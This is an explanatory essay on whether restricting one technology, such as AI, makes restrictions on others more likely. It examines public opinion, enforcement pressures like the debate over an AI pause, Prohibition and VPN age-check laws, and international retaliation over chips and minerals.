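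The success of the airline reform probably helped the trucking reform pass. Some of the same politicians worked on both, and they could point to lower fares. But high inflation also made anything that might cut prices attractive, and economists had criticized the controls on airlines, trucks and railways for years. Chicago Booth's *Why Less Regulation Isn't Necessarily Better* traces the idea of deregulation to Chicago economists such as George Stigler and Milton Friedman. Several railways had gone bankrupt, and Congress had begun to relax their controls in 1976, before it deregulated the airlines, so for railways a common cause seems more likely than the airlines' example.

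Both waves stayed among similar industries. Restrictions spread from railways to trucks because the two competed for the same freight, and the later reforms loosened the same kind of control over prices and entry. Those reforms didn't lead Congress to relax every other kind of rule. Congress strengthened the law on air pollution in 1977, and in December 1980, months after deregulating trucking, it passed a law that made companies pay to clean up toxic waste.

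### Does growth in one field predict growth in another?

These are single cases, and a systematic answer would require counting rules in many fields. Christoph Knill, a political scientist in Munich, has led much of this work. His project covered social and environmental policy in 25 countries, and he told the ERC that regardless of sector and country, "we see a trend that overall policies are accumulating". Policies accumulated faster where the bodies that write them are more separate from those that carry them out. *Policy Accumulation* (Adam, Hurka and colleagues, 2019) also compares these two fields with morality policy, which covers subjects such as abortion, and describes accumulation as a uniform trend in democracies.

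If the number of policies grows in every field, a country with more environmental policies than it had in 1980 will usually have more social policies too, even if neither increase caused the other. A better test would be whether a country that adds environmental policies unusually fast also adds social policies unusually fast in the following years.

Published research gives little sign that growth in one field's rules strongly drives growth in others. CORDIS, the EU's database of research results, reports that in 21 rich countries over 45 years, policies accumulated differently across periods, sectors and countries. *Growing state activity and complex policy systems*, by Limberg, Knill and Steinebach, also found large differences in the size and complexity of countries' policies. If the connection were strong, we would expect policies in different fields to grow at more similar rates. A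 weaker connection could easily exist without showing up in such broad patterns.

Restrictions in different fields may also share a common cause. Lenz, Knill and Steinebach, in *Addition Bias among Policymakers as Driver of Policy Accumulation*, suggest that policymakers tend to solve problems by adding something rather than taking something away, which would make rules accumulate in every field at once. *The growth of policies, rules, and regulations* (Hinterleitner, Knill and Steinebach, 2023) reviews a large literature that measures growth in many ways, not all of which count restrictions.

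That last problem is serious because making a law more liberal can increase the number of rules, as Fernández-i-Marín, Hinterleitner and colleagues (2025) found for abortion law in *More Liberty, More Rules?*. A complete ban takes one sentence, while a law that permits abortion in some circumstances has to say which ones, who decides and where it may take place. Similarly, a country that replaced a ban on gene editing with a permit system would have more rules and more gene editing. *The growth in the size of the New Zealand Statute book* (2024) finds that regulation there has become both deeper and broader, but leaves to later research which subjects grew most. We therefore can't use page counts to tell whether restrictions on technology spread.

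### What could an AI regulator lend to others?

Whether an AI agency would make other restrictions easier to pass depends on what it can do. Three capabilities appear in many proposals: tracking AI chips, testing models and issuing licences.

The agency would track chips by requiring manufacturers and data centres to report who owns large numbers of them and where they are. It could use the same records to enforce export controls or plan electricity supply, and with some changes it could extend them to other heavy users of computing, such as cryptocurrency miners. The records would be useless for regulating DNA synthesizers, because they wouldn't show which laboratories own the machines. Still, officials who had learned to run a register of expensive machines from a few manufacturers might be able to set up a second one more quickly, though it would need its own data and inspectors.

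Experience in testing AI models would transfer mainly to other products that contain AI, such as driverless cars, medical software and weapons. Biology is an important exception, because the agency needs virus experts to find out whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, and those experts could also advise on which DNA orders a supplier should refuse. The testers would be almost no help with nuclear reactors or supersonic aircraft.

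Licensing staff are the easiest to transfer, because lawyers who can draft license conditions, handle appeals and defend decisions in court could do so for almost any technology. But most rich countries already have many such people in the agencies that license medicines, aircraft and nuclear power stations, so a government that wanted to license DNA synthesizers could borrow them.

In the earlier example, suppose the medicines regulator could cut the fixed cost of the DNA licence from $10 million to $7.5 million, and the AI agency could cut it to $7 million. The licence, worth $8 million, would now pass with or without the AI agency. The agency would make a difference only for rules worth between $7 million and $7.5 million, a sixth of the original range. It would matter more in a country with few other regulators, or for technologies such as autonomous robots, which no existing agency's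 staff know how to test.

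## Does accepting one restriction change what the public will accept next?

An AI agency might make a licence for DNA synthesizers cheaper to run, but legislators would still have to vote for the licence, and few will if their voters object. Opponents of AI regulation often expect that living with restrictions on AI will make voters object less. People used to AI developers asking for permission may find it natural for laboratories to ask too.

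In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh examined how one decision could make other people more likely to take a second one, even when the two are clearly different. Voters have little time for politics and know little about most policies, so they rely on shortcuts, and an earlier law can affect the conclusions they reach this way. An AI law could therefore make voters less opposed to licensing DNA synthesizers. In a simple model of politics, where most voters know what they want, they would oppose it just as much as before.

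### How one law could lead to another

People sometimes treat a law as evidence about the world. Volokh's example is peyote, a cactus that causes hallucinations. Someone who knows nothing about it may reasonably assume that Congress consulted experts before banning it and conclude that it is dangerous. He cites a survey in which 43 percent of people supported racial preferences in federal contracting, but 57 percent did when the interviewer mentioned that Congress had enacted them.

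That is a large effect, but it concerns support for the same policy that Congress had enacted. To spill over, a law would have to change people's views about a different technology. In *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, a later version of the argument on The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh says this depends on what people think the law was for. People who take an AI licence to mean that powerful technologies need permission may want one for DNA synthesizers too, but they have no reason to if they think its purpose is to keep people in control of machines. He expects laws to change attitudes most when people have no strong views, find the question complicated and trust the legislature. Most people probably have no strong views on DNA synthesizers, but few Americans trust Congress. A survey could test the effect by telling a random half of respondents about an existing AI law and then asking everyone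 about DNA synthesizers.

Judges can also draw conclusions from laws on other subjects. In 1970 the US Supreme Court recognized a right to sue over wrongful deaths under maritime law, although no statute required this. The Court gave as one reason that every state had by then passed a law allowing such suits. A single AI statute would carry much less weight than these many laws that agreed with each other.

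A first law can also make a second one cheaper to enforce. With a register of guns, police who wanted to confiscate them could go straight to the owners instead of searching every home. Volokh notes that confiscation followed registration in England, New York City and Australia, though he says nobody can be sure that the registers helped cause it. Better evidence would come from comparing places with and without a register when someone proposed a ban, and checking whether officials relied on the register to estimate the cost. A register of guns, like one of AI chips, mainly helps enforce restrictions on the technology it covers.

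Small changes may escape notice. Hardly anyone owns a .50-calibre rifle, so most people wouldn't bother to oppose a ban on them. Journalists prefer big, new stories, and may have lost interest by the sixth or seventh step. In 1993 an official in Princeton, New Jersey, said that a health commission rule on cigarette machines was meant to protect minors and wouldn't lead to a total ban on smoking in public places. In 2000 the same commission banned smoking in all public places, including restaurants and taverns. The first rule may have had little to do with the ban, since many American cities were restricting smoking at the time. A survey could test this mechanism by asking one group to accept or reject a complete ban, and another to accept or reject each step towards it.

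If small steps do work this way, they better explain why restrictions on one technology tighten than why they spread to other technologies. Journalists who have lost interest after several rules on AI might still be interested in the first rule on gene editing.

Finally, a victory can make a movement look strong. In May 1991 the House of Representatives passed the Brady Bill, which imposed a waiting period on people buying handguns. Representative Charles Schumer declared that the gun lobby had lost its grip on Congress. Legislators don't know exactly how many votes they will lose by taking a position, so they may take one defeat for the gun lobby as a sign that they can safely oppose it again. Yet five months later the House voted 247 to 177 against adding a ban on 13 models of assault weapon to a crime bill. Congress did enact the Brady Bill in 1993 and a ban on assault weapons in 1994,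 so the first victory may have helped after a delay, but fear of crime could also explain both laws.

This mechanism could spread from one technology to another fairly easily, because legislators who watched AI companies lose might decide that biotechnology companies are weak too. The best evidence would be legislators who changed their votes on biotechnology after the AI law passed, even though their constituents' views hadn't changed.

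But winning can weaken a movement. Donations to anti-alcohol groups fell sharply after Prohibition began, partly because prominent supporters thought they had already won. American environmental groups received more money under Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush than under Bill Clinton, even after a researcher adjusted for other influences. A law can also mobilize its opponents, or disappoint its supporters if it doesn't work. So an AI law could make later restrictions less likely, and Volokh's analysis can't show which effect would be larger.

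Volokh also points out that voters may reject a law that most of them consider good because some of them fear what it will lead to. He suggests combining a restriction with a concession to the other side, so that neither side looks like the winner. For example, a bill to license AI developers could also speed up the approval of new medicines.

### Alarm that feeds on itself

Public alarm can grow without any new evidence of danger. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) starts from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. When people talk about a risk, others find it easier to imagine, take it more seriously and talk about it themselves. Kuran and Sunstein call this an availability cascade. Some people join in because they assume others know more than they do, and some because they don't want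 to seem callous or odd.

A simple model shows how a cascade can mislead people who each behave sensibly. Suppose a technology is safe, but nobody knows this. Each person has a private clue that is right 60 percent of the time, and people give their opinions one after another. Each person weighs their own clue and the earlier opinions, and tosses a coin if the evidence is evenly balanced. If the first two speakers both call the technology dangerous, the third will agree even if their own clue suggests it is safe, because the two opinions together outweigh one clue. Everyone who speaks later will agree for the same reason.

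The first speaker calls the safe technology dangerous with probability 0.4. The second then agrees with probability 0.7, the 0.4 chance of a wrong clue plus half of the 0.6 chance of a right one. Both therefore call it dangerous with probability 0.28 and, by the same reasoning, both call it safe with probability 0.48. If they disagree, their opinions cancel out and the process starts again. The crowd ends up calling the technology dangerous with probability 0.28 ÷ (0.28 + 0.48), or about 37 percent. A large crowd that pooled all its clues would almost certainly get the right answer.

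Activists, companies and officials can start cascades deliberately by publicizing striking cases. Environmental groups used the accident at Three Mile Island to call for tighter regulation, and companies publicize huge damages awards to win support for limits on lawsuits. Kuran and Sunstein think such campaigns often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems.

A cascade makes one risk vivid, so it doesn't obviously spread to others. Sunstein's *Precautions against What?* (2005) uses the same heuristic to help explain why different nations fear different things. Weber and Ancker give his example of Canadians, who worried more about SARS after an outbreak in Toronto, while Americans worried more about terrorism after the September 2001 attacks. They also describe a survey, taken soon after a public campaign about heroin in Hong Kong, in which students there rated illegal drugs as more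 hazardous than American students did. If publicity usually works like this, we would expect a scattered pattern of restrictions, much like the one researchers found when they compared the United States and Europe on a hundred randomly chosen risks.

Alarm could still spread if one danger reminds people of another, or if a scandal destroys their trust in officials, as mad cow disease may have done. But then alarm would have caused both restrictions, rather than the first leading to the second, unless the first restriction had added to the alarm.

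### The public as a thermostat

There is also evidence that people want less of a policy after the government expands it, and more after the government cuts it back. Political scientists call this thermostatic opinion, because a thermostat turns off the heat once a room is warm enough. This is the best evidence against the idea that each restriction increases public demand for the next.

*The Public as Thermostat* (Wlezien, 1995) defines demand for a policy as the gap between how much of it people want and how much they have. Surveys can't easily measure how much people want, but since 1973 the General Social Survey has asked Americans whether the country spends too little, too much or about the right amount on various things. Wlezien calculated net support for more spending by subtracting the percentage answering "too much" from the percentage answering "too little".

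He then compared changes in net support with changes in the federal budget between 1977 and 1991. When Congress increased the defence budget by 1 percent, net support for more defence spending fell by about 2.7 points. When it increased total spending on cities, education, the environment, health and welfare by 1 percent, net support for more spending on each of them fell by about 0.18 points. People responded much more clearly to total social spending than to the budget for any one social programme, perhaps because they hear that the government has cut social programmes without hearing which ones.

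Van Hauwaert, Wlezien and Carlin (2025), in *What moves (spending) mood?*, found much the same over a longer period. They studied education, the environment, health and welfare, using budget figures from 1976 to 2019. An extra $100 billion a year in total social spending, in 2012 dollars, lowered net support for more spending in each area by about 2.4 points on average. Spending in the area itself had no reliable additional effect, though there were signs of one in welfare.

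If people thought about restrictions in the same way, an AI law would make them less keen to restrict DNA synthesizers, because the government would already be doing more about technology. That would be the opposite of spillover. But these studies are about spending, which people may think of as a total because it all comes out of their taxes. They may not think of rules on AI and gene editing that way.

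A fall in demand also doesn't prove that people have become less favourable to restriction. Suppose people want AI rules with a strictness of 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the current rules are at 20. Parliament then passes a law that raises the strictness to 50 and persuades people to want 65. The gap between the rules people want and the rules they have shrinks from 40 to 15, so fewer people ask for stricter rules, even though the law has made the public favour stricter rules than before. We can avoid this problem by asking about DNA synthesizers, because the AI law leaves the rules on them unchanged. Demand for rules on DNA synthesizers should rise if the law has made people more willing to restrict technology in general, and fall if people respond to the total amount of restriction.

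Thermostatic opinion may also depend on political parties. Van Hauwaert and colleagues found that net support for more social spending was about 3 points lower under Democratic presidents, even at the same level of spending, probably because people assume that Democrats spend more. Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues (2021), in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, argue that the thermostat works on issues that divide the parties, where people can guess what the government is doing from who runs it. Worry about AI crosses party lines, so people may not be able to guess much about AI policy from which party is in power.

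### Do attitudes to different technologies move together?

In 1991 the political scientist James Stimson showed that American opinion on many issues moves together, in a liberal or conservative direction. He called this the public's policy mood. Wlezien's average of net support for social spending has a correlation of 0.97 with Stimson's measure. A similar mood about technology could make several restrictions popular at once.

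Even on social spending, opinions move together only partly. Van Hauwaert and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.55 between two areas of spending, and nearly half of the movement was specific to one area. Part of the shared movement comes from the economy, since people want more social spending of every kind when the country grows richer. Opinion on some issues hardly follows the general mood. Stimson found that opinion on abortion is largely unrelated to opinion on other issues, and Wlezien left space exploration out of his analysis partly because support for it had little in common with support for social programmes.

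Psychologists have also looked for a general attitude to risk, and mostly haven't found one. Weber and Ancker report that people who take risks when they gamble are not especially likely to take risks with their health, careers or friendships. In one experiment, Chinese students took more risks than American students with money, but not with medicine or academic work. In another, people in China, the United States, Germany and Poland said how much they would pay for risky investments. The differences between countries came entirely from how large people thought the risks were, not from how willing they were to accept a risk of a given size. If caution is this specific, a restriction on AI can't easily make people more cautious about everything, though it could still make them think a particular technology is more dangerous than they had realized.

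Some people may dislike several technologies for the same reason. People in many countries especially fear risks that seem catastrophic or unfamiliar, which could describe both nuclear power and engineered viruses. According to one theory, people who care most about equality also distrust any technology that might harm the poor or the environment, though critics doubt that the theory's questionnaire measures culture properly. If these explanations are right, the same person would be wary of both AI and gene editing even if no government had restricted either.

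Europe's dispute over GM food could show whether attitudes toward one technology carry over to others. By 2010, more than a decade after European governments stopped approving new GM crops, people had had plenty of time to turn against related technologies. That year the Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, asked whether various technologies would improve life over the next 20 years. Seventy-seven percent of respondents said yes for computers and information technology, 53 percent for biotechnology and genetic engineering, 41 percent for nanotechnology and 39 percent for nuclear energy. The low figure for nanotechnology mostly reflects unfamiliarity, because another 40 percent had no opinion. More than four in five people had never heard of synthetic biology.

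Rejecting GM food hadn't turned most Europeans against biotechnology, let alone computers. But the people who disliked GM food most may also have become suspicious of nanotechnology. A single survey can't show whether they did, because that would require following the same people from before the GM dispute began.

Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) gives figures from the poll covered in AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). In that poll, 64 percent of respondents said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said about right and 8 percent said too slow. About half also considered it very or extremely important for the government to promote technological innovation, so worrying about AI doesn't seem to mean being hostile to technology.

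In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 50 percent in 2025. Support for building more nuclear power stations also rose, from 43 percent in 2020 to 59 percent in 2025. If attitudes to all technologies moved together, support for nuclear power should have fallen.

Confidence in scientists fell from 87 percent in April 2020 to 76 percent in October 2024, but most of the drop came before the end of 2022. Worry about AI had hardly changed by then. It jumped from 38 to 52 percent within about eight months, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The timing suggests that the worry came from AI itself rather than from a general loss of faith in science.

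Even if all these attitudes had moved together, a common cause could explain that just as well as spillover could. The polls also can't show how opinion changes after a restriction, because they measure worry and the United States placed few restrictions on AI in those years. To find out, pollsters could ask people about DNA synthesizers in two similar states, only one of which is about to license AI developers, and ask again a year after the law takes effect.

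## Does enforcing one ban require wider control?

A government may restrict a technology that nobody dislikes if it can't otherwise enforce a restriction on another one. When people can easily get round a ban, the government can tolerate the evasion, drop the ban, or restrict whatever makes the evasion possible. The third response would be cross-technology spillover, and it could happen without any change in public mood. This matters for AI because a ban on training powerful models might become easier to evade every year.

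### Barnett's argument

Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch, which studies trends in AI, made this case in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023). He was unsure about short pauses and wrote about indefinite ones. He estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance of restrictions with no fixed expiry that would delay advanced AI by more than ten years.

He inferred from an estimate of how much computing the human brain does that developers should eventually be able to train a human-level AI with about 10^24 calculations, which cost roughly $1 million in 2023. The price of computing had halved every two to three years since 1945. If an international ban on AI hardware raised its price by 1,000 percent, or elevenfold, hardware progress alone would bring the price back down in seven to ten years, since that takes about three and a half halvings.

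Better algorithms would shorten the wait. In computer vision, researchers had been halving the computing needed for the same performance about every nine months. If both trends continued, together they would cancel the elevenfold rise in about two years. Barnett points out that better algorithms come from small experiments and shared ideas, so stopping them would mean policing what people ordinarily consider free speech.

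Countries would also have a strong reason to cheat. Governments have repeatedly tried to get rid of tax havens and failed, because each haven profits from being one. A country that developed AI while the others held back could gain far more. Barnett therefore expects that a long pause would need something like a world government, and perhaps wars against countries that refused to join. Once small groups could afford to train advanced AI, that government would have to watch individuals too. He quotes Nick Bostrom's scenario in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones around their neck. He concludes that a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly take a global police state, though he says this is uncertain.

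Barnett mainly worries about tyranny, but his argument also implies that enforcing one ban could lead to other restrictions. Officials looking for hidden training runs would have reasons to restrict powerful home computers, encrypted messages and computer science publications, even if they had nothing against any of these.

One reader replied that people and governments would almost certainly end a pause before they accepted totalitarianism. Barnett answered that about 26 percent of the world's population already lives in closed autocracies. This figure shows that closed autocracies are common, but not that a democracy would become one to enforce a ban.

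### Would the culture outlast the ban?

Finally, Barnett argues that the distrust and corruption of a police state could outlast the pause. He compares this to Germany. Before the division, he says, political culture in the east and west differed only slightly, but decades after reunification easterners are still much more likely to vote for socialist politicians.

The two parts of Germany were less alike at the start than he suggests. Becker, Mergele and Woessmann showed in 2020 that many social and economic statistics already differed along the later border before the Second World War. About a fifth of the eastern population left for the west before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who left were not a random sample. Some of the difference in voting therefore has causes other than communist rule.

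Better evidence for Barnett comes from comparisons within East Germany, where the Stasi, the secret police, recruited more informers in some districts than in others. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021) compared places on either side of district borders. They found that people trusted others less and took less part in politics where there had been more informers, even long after reunification, so surveillance itself probably did lasting damage.

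But this harm was a loss of trust, and Barnett offers no evidence that it made East Germans more eager to restrict technology. The surveillance also ended soon after the Wall fell. Protesters occupied the Stasi's offices within weeks, and the government dissolved the service early in 1990. The comparison would also apply only if a pause on AI became extremely intrusive, because the East German state controlled schools, newspapers and most jobs as well as spying on people.

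### Heninger's reply

Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the history of technology for clues about AI, replied in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (2023). He thinks people expect a ban on AI to have drastic consequences because they expect AI itself to be so important. Someone told in 1978 how little nuclear power the United States would build might have expected the same, yet regulation held back that one industry while the rest of society went on much as before. His other examples include research on cooling the planet artificially, medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers, and genetically modifying people.

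Heninger also explains why research often doesn't move abroad. Most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, which need educated workers, investors, reliable courts and the prospect of profit. Countries that flout international rules rarely have all of these. He adds that only a few companies can make some of the equipment needed for AI, and that training the leading models takes a lot of expensive hardware, which is easy to track.

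Heninger concedes that most of his evidence is about global pauses of around 50 years. He thinks it is useful for judging a 100-year pause but much less useful for a 1,000-year one. Barnett accepted that ordinary regulation might hold AI back for 50 years, so they disagree mainly about what happens later. Heninger doubts that a police state would last longer than milder institutions, because either would last only if each new generation was persuaded that it was worth keeping.

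In his reply, he accepts some of Barnett's premises, including that people can do AI research remotely and copy a finished system easily. He also says that preventing an invention is much easier than stopping it from spreading. That supports his argument when nobody has built the system yet, but weakens it once somebody has published a capable model, because the government then has to control the copies.

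Heninger doesn't refute the premise about falling costs either. He expects algorithms to improve much more slowly during a long pause, as money and talent move to other industries. This is plausible, but chipmakers would still improve their products for games, phones and scientific research. Suppose algorithms stopped improving and the price of computing halved only every five years, about half its historical pace. A training run that cost $100 million at the start of a pause would then cost about $100,000 after 50 years.

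On the temptation to cheat, Heninger argues that politicians have only been told that AI would make their country rich, and they hear similar promises about other technologies. This argument becomes less convincing as AI products earn more money, because politicians can then see what they would be giving up.

Barnett's cost figures date from 2023 and need updating. If his trends had continued, 10^24 calculations would cost between $350,000 and $500,000 by late 2026, and progress at the pace of computer vision would have cut the number of calculations needed for the same result by a factor of 16. These are extrapolations, and actual prices also depend on how scarce chips are. Barnett guessed that 10^24 calculations might eventually be enough to automate nearly all intellectual work. By outside estimates, OpenAI used about twenty times as much computing to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023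 and fell far short of that level.

### Alcohol prohibition

The United States banned the manufacture, transport and sale of alcoholic drinks from January 1920 to December 1933. The ban was easy to evade, since anyone with sugar, yeast and a simple still could make spirits. If Barnett's mechanism is real, we should see some of it during this period.

Federal policing grew under Prohibition. Congress created a Prohibition Unit with about 1,500 agents at first. It also gave the Coast Guard old navy destroyers to chase smugglers, and in 1929 it raised the maximum prison sentence for selling alcohol to five years. Federal prisons became badly overcrowded, and in 1930 Congress set up a bureau to run them.

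During Prohibition, bootleggers depended on two fairly new technologies, cars and telephones. In 1925 the Supreme Court ruled that police could search a car without a warrant if they had good reason to think it carried alcohol. In 1928, in the case of Seattle bootlegger Roy Olmstead, it ruled five to four that agents could tap telephone lines without a warrant. Prohibition therefore led to more surveillance of people using cars and telephones, though Americans could still buy both freely.

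Industrial alcohol is a clearer case of spillover. Factories needed it to make paint, solvents and many other products. Bootleggers diverted it and tried to distil out the poisons that made it undrinkable. Officials responded by requiring manufacturers to add more poison, and many people died from drinking the alcohol. Bootleggers also used enormous quantities of sugar, but Congress didn't restrict it, presumably because so many households and businesses needed it.

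Prohibition probably influenced how Americans enforced their drug laws more than whether they had them. Federal narcotics agents worked inside the Prohibition Unit during the 1920s, and Harry Anslinger, the first head of the separate Bureau of Narcotics, had been a Prohibition official. The historian Lisa McGirr argues in *The War on Alcohol* (2015) that the campaign against alcohol laid the foundations for the later one against drugs. But Congress had already restricted opium and cocaine in 1914. Britain, which never prohibited alcohol, restricted both drugs by 1920 and cannabis during the 1920s, before Congress did so in 1937.

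Guns are a better example. Gangs that sold illegal alcohol fought each other with machine guns, and in 1934 Congress put a heavy tax on those weapons and on sawn-off shotguns. Bank robbers had also frightened the public, so Prohibition was not the only cause. The Treasury's lawyers used the same method for cannabis in 1937, weeks after the Supreme Court upheld the gun tax. Each law can be traced to the one before, but the gun tax came after Prohibition was repealed, so it did nothing to help enforce the ban. It dealt with violence that Prohibition had encouraged.

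Some of the new powers survived repeal. Police can still search cars under the 1925 ruling, and the Treasury kept a smaller alcohol unit that later took over enforcing the gun law and eventually became the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives. But Congress limited wiretapping in 1934, and the Supreme Court threw out wiretap evidence in another alcohol case in 1937 and overturned the Olmstead ruling in 1967.

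However, Americans did not accept ever more control to make the ban work. New York repealed its own enforcement law in 1923 and left the job to federal agents, and the country ended national prohibition ten years later. This fits the reader's reply to Barnett, and also Scott Alexander's view that voters would abandon an AI ban once it restricted their laptops. But governments could tolerate a lot of illegal drinking. They would find it much harder to tolerate any evasion of an AI ban if they believed that one secretly trained model could kill everyone.

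### Age checks and VPNs

Laws that require websites to check users' ages are a more recent test. A virtual private network (VPN) sends a person's internet traffic through a computer somewhere else, so a website can't easily tell where that person is. Many people and businesses use VPNs for security, but a VPN can also make someone in a place with age checks appear to be in a place without them.

British websites had to introduce strict age checks for pornography in July 2025. According to the UK government's *Children’s circumvention behaviours online*, the number of people using VPN apps each day doubled to about 1.5 million, then fell to 900,000 by November. Nobody knew how many were children. In *Highly effective age assurance must keep children safe*, the Children's Commissioner still asked the government to look into VPNs, arguing that a check doesn't work if a child can get round it.

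Pressure for restrictions then grew quickly. That autumn, a minister told the House of Lords that the government had no current plans to ban VPNs but had ruled nothing out, LBC reported. In January 2026 the Lords voted 207 to 159 to prohibit companies from providing VPNs to under-18s, according to ISPreview's *House of Lords Votes to Ban UK Children from Using Internet VPNs* (2026). In February the prime minister, Keir Starmer, proposed powers to limit children's use of VPNs. ISPreview's *Government Set to Restrict UK Children’s Use of Internet VPNs* (2026) describes the proposals as last-minute amendments to two bills.

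The UK government dropped its plan to restrict VPNs in July. A survey of more than 2,000 children had found that about a quarter of those aged 11 to 17 had used a VPN, mostly for privacy, while only around 7 percent of children used one to reach age-restricted material. Stan (2026) points out in *The UK drops its VPN restrictions plan* that nearly half of the children who dodged age checks did so by entering a false date of birth. On these figures, a ban would have taken VPNs away from two or three other children for every one who used them to get round a check.

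The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Growing up in the online world* (2026) states, "We will not ban or age-gate VPNs." It cites the risks to privacy and business, and the chance that children would switch to less safe VPNs. But the government also asked Ofcom, the communications regulator, to study how websites could detect VPN traffic, and said it would act if evasion became a serious problem. The government plans to ban under-16s from social media in spring 2027, which would give it more to enforce.

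In the United States, Utah had required pornography sites to check ages since 2023, and in 2026 it made them liable even when a VPN made a user in Utah appear to be somewhere else. The bill's sponsor, Calvin Musselman, said of VPNs that "this is clearly a way around not having to age-gate", according to KSL's *Judge temporarily blocks Utah's new age verification law in Pornhub lawsuit*. He also said that the law doesn't restrict access to VPNs. The digital-rights group EFF, which opposes the law, warned that sites unable to locate their users might block every known VPN or check the age of every visitor worldwide.

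In September 2026 a federal judge suspended this part of the law because it made sites liable for any mistake about a user's location. Alajaji (2026), in *Court Agrees with EFF*, welcomed the ruling, arguing that the law demanded something technically impossible. Musselman agreed that the legislature might have gone too far and said he might revise the law.

Wisconsin's legislators went further at first. Their age-check bill required sites to block anyone connecting through a known VPN, but they removed the clause in February after an outcry, and the governor vetoed the amended bill in April, according to the Free Speech Coalition's *Wisconsin AB 105 / SB 130*. The coalition represents the adult industry and opposed the bill.

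The age checks came before these proposals, and the proposals' backers gave evasion as their reason. Worry about children explains the age checks, but it can't alone explain why legislators turned to VPNs, since they would have had little interest in VPNs if sites had no checks to evade. The evidence for a causal link is therefore good, but the link is far from automatic. Most American states with age checks have not restricted VPNs, Britain decided against limits, and a court blocked Utah's.

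Governments that face less opposition from courts and campaigners have gone further. Russia blocks many websites, and in 2017 it passed a law against VPNs that let people reach them. Its motive was censorship rather than child protection, but it too was trying to enforce an existing ban.

### When is this kind of spillover likely?

A ban is likely to create pressure for wider control when people can easily evade it using tools that also have other uses. If evasion is difficult, the government doesn't need to restrict anything else. If a tool is useful only for evasion, banning it helps enforce the first ban without affecting other people.

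A tool's other uses also give people reasons to oppose restricting it. Businesses and privacy campaigners defended VPNs, and limiting sugar to stop bootleggers would have angered bakers. Governments are therefore more likely to restrict a tool when it has few users, when courts and voters can't easily stop them, or when they think even a little evasion of the original ban would be disastrous.

Enforcing a ban on the largest AI training runs doesn't yet require controlling ordinary computers, because these runs need thousands of specialized chips, which inspectors can look for in data centres. If developers could do this training on ordinary computers, the government would have to choose between restricting those computers and letting the ban fail.

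## Do restrictions spread through international disputes?

A restriction can also provoke a foreign government to impose one of its own. In December 2024 the United States tightened its controls on chips for AI. The next day China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers need for chips, night-vision equipment and ammunition. The ban hurt American industry, and China could offer to lift it. China wasn't responding to public opposition to these metals, and it didn't need the ban to enforce another rule.

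### Why governments tie two matters together

Issue linkage means combining two separate matters in one negotiation or dispute. In *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, Tollison and Willett (1979) noted that most famous cases looked like attempts to use power in one area to get one's way in another. In 1971, for example, President Nixon got Japan to limit its textile exports by linking them to the return of Okinawa, which American forces had occupied since the Second World War. He refused to use security in the same way against South Korea, Taiwan and Hong Kong, although he had similar leverage over their textile exports.

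Tollison and Willett added a friendlier reason for linkage. Two governments that can't agree on either of two matters may still agree on both together. Suppose country A wants its neighbour B to clean up a river, and B wants A to let in its cloth:

| Agreement | Gain to A | Gain to B |
|---|---|---|
| B cleans the river | +5 | −3 |
| A lets in B's cloth | −2 | +6 |
| Both | +3 | +3 |

B refuses the first agreement and A refuses the second, but both gain from the two together. Joint talks also take more time and effort. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, credit early work on linkage with identifying this drawback. If the extra bargaining reduced each side's gain by more than 3, neither would benefit from the deal.

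In *Why Collaborate?* (1980), the political scientist Ernst Haas examined how governments decide what counts as one issue. He called a linkage between two matters tactical if they have nothing in common except the bargain, and substantive if new knowledge or new goals have persuaded officials that they are parts of one problem. A tactical linkage should end with the bargain, while a substantive one could last much longer.

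### How the same device adds and removes restrictions

Now suppose A restricts chip exports, so that A gains 2 and B loses 5. B could retaliate by restricting its mineral exports. A would lose 6 from this, but B's own mines would also lose 1 in sales, so B would not have restricted minerals without the dispute. With both restrictions in place, A is at −4 and B is at −6. If they then agree to a package deal that drops both restrictions, each returns to zero and is better off.

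Retaliating is risky because B ends up at −6 instead of −5 if A never gives way. If A would not lift its chip controls otherwise, retaliation is worthwhile for B when the chance of a deal is more than one in six. But if A expects lasting retaliation, it does better not to restrict chips in the first place, so the threat of linkage can also prevent restrictions.

The result depends on how much A values its chip controls. If they are worth 8 to A, it would rather keep them and go without the minerals, because it still comes out ahead by 8 − 6 = 2. A then won't agree to drop both restrictions, so both stay.

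Package deals can also loosen restrictions unrelated to retaliation. In *Negotiating Trade*, David Flath argues that wide-ranging trade talks make a single industry less likely to win protection at everyone else's expense, because the talks address protection for many industries together.

### Chips and minerals, 2022 to 2025

The chip dispute began in October 2022, when the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. In July 2023 China announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences. It announced similar rules for graphite in October 2023, three days after the United States tightened its chip controls, and for antimony in August 2024. The rules applied to buyers in every country, and Chinese officials said they were not aimed at anyone in particular, so the only evidence linking them to the chip controls is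 their timing and the rivalry between the two countries.

There is better evidence that the December 2024 ban was retaliation. The official notice cited national security, but the ban came within a day of the new chip controls and singled out the United States. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) describes the ban as retaliation for those controls.

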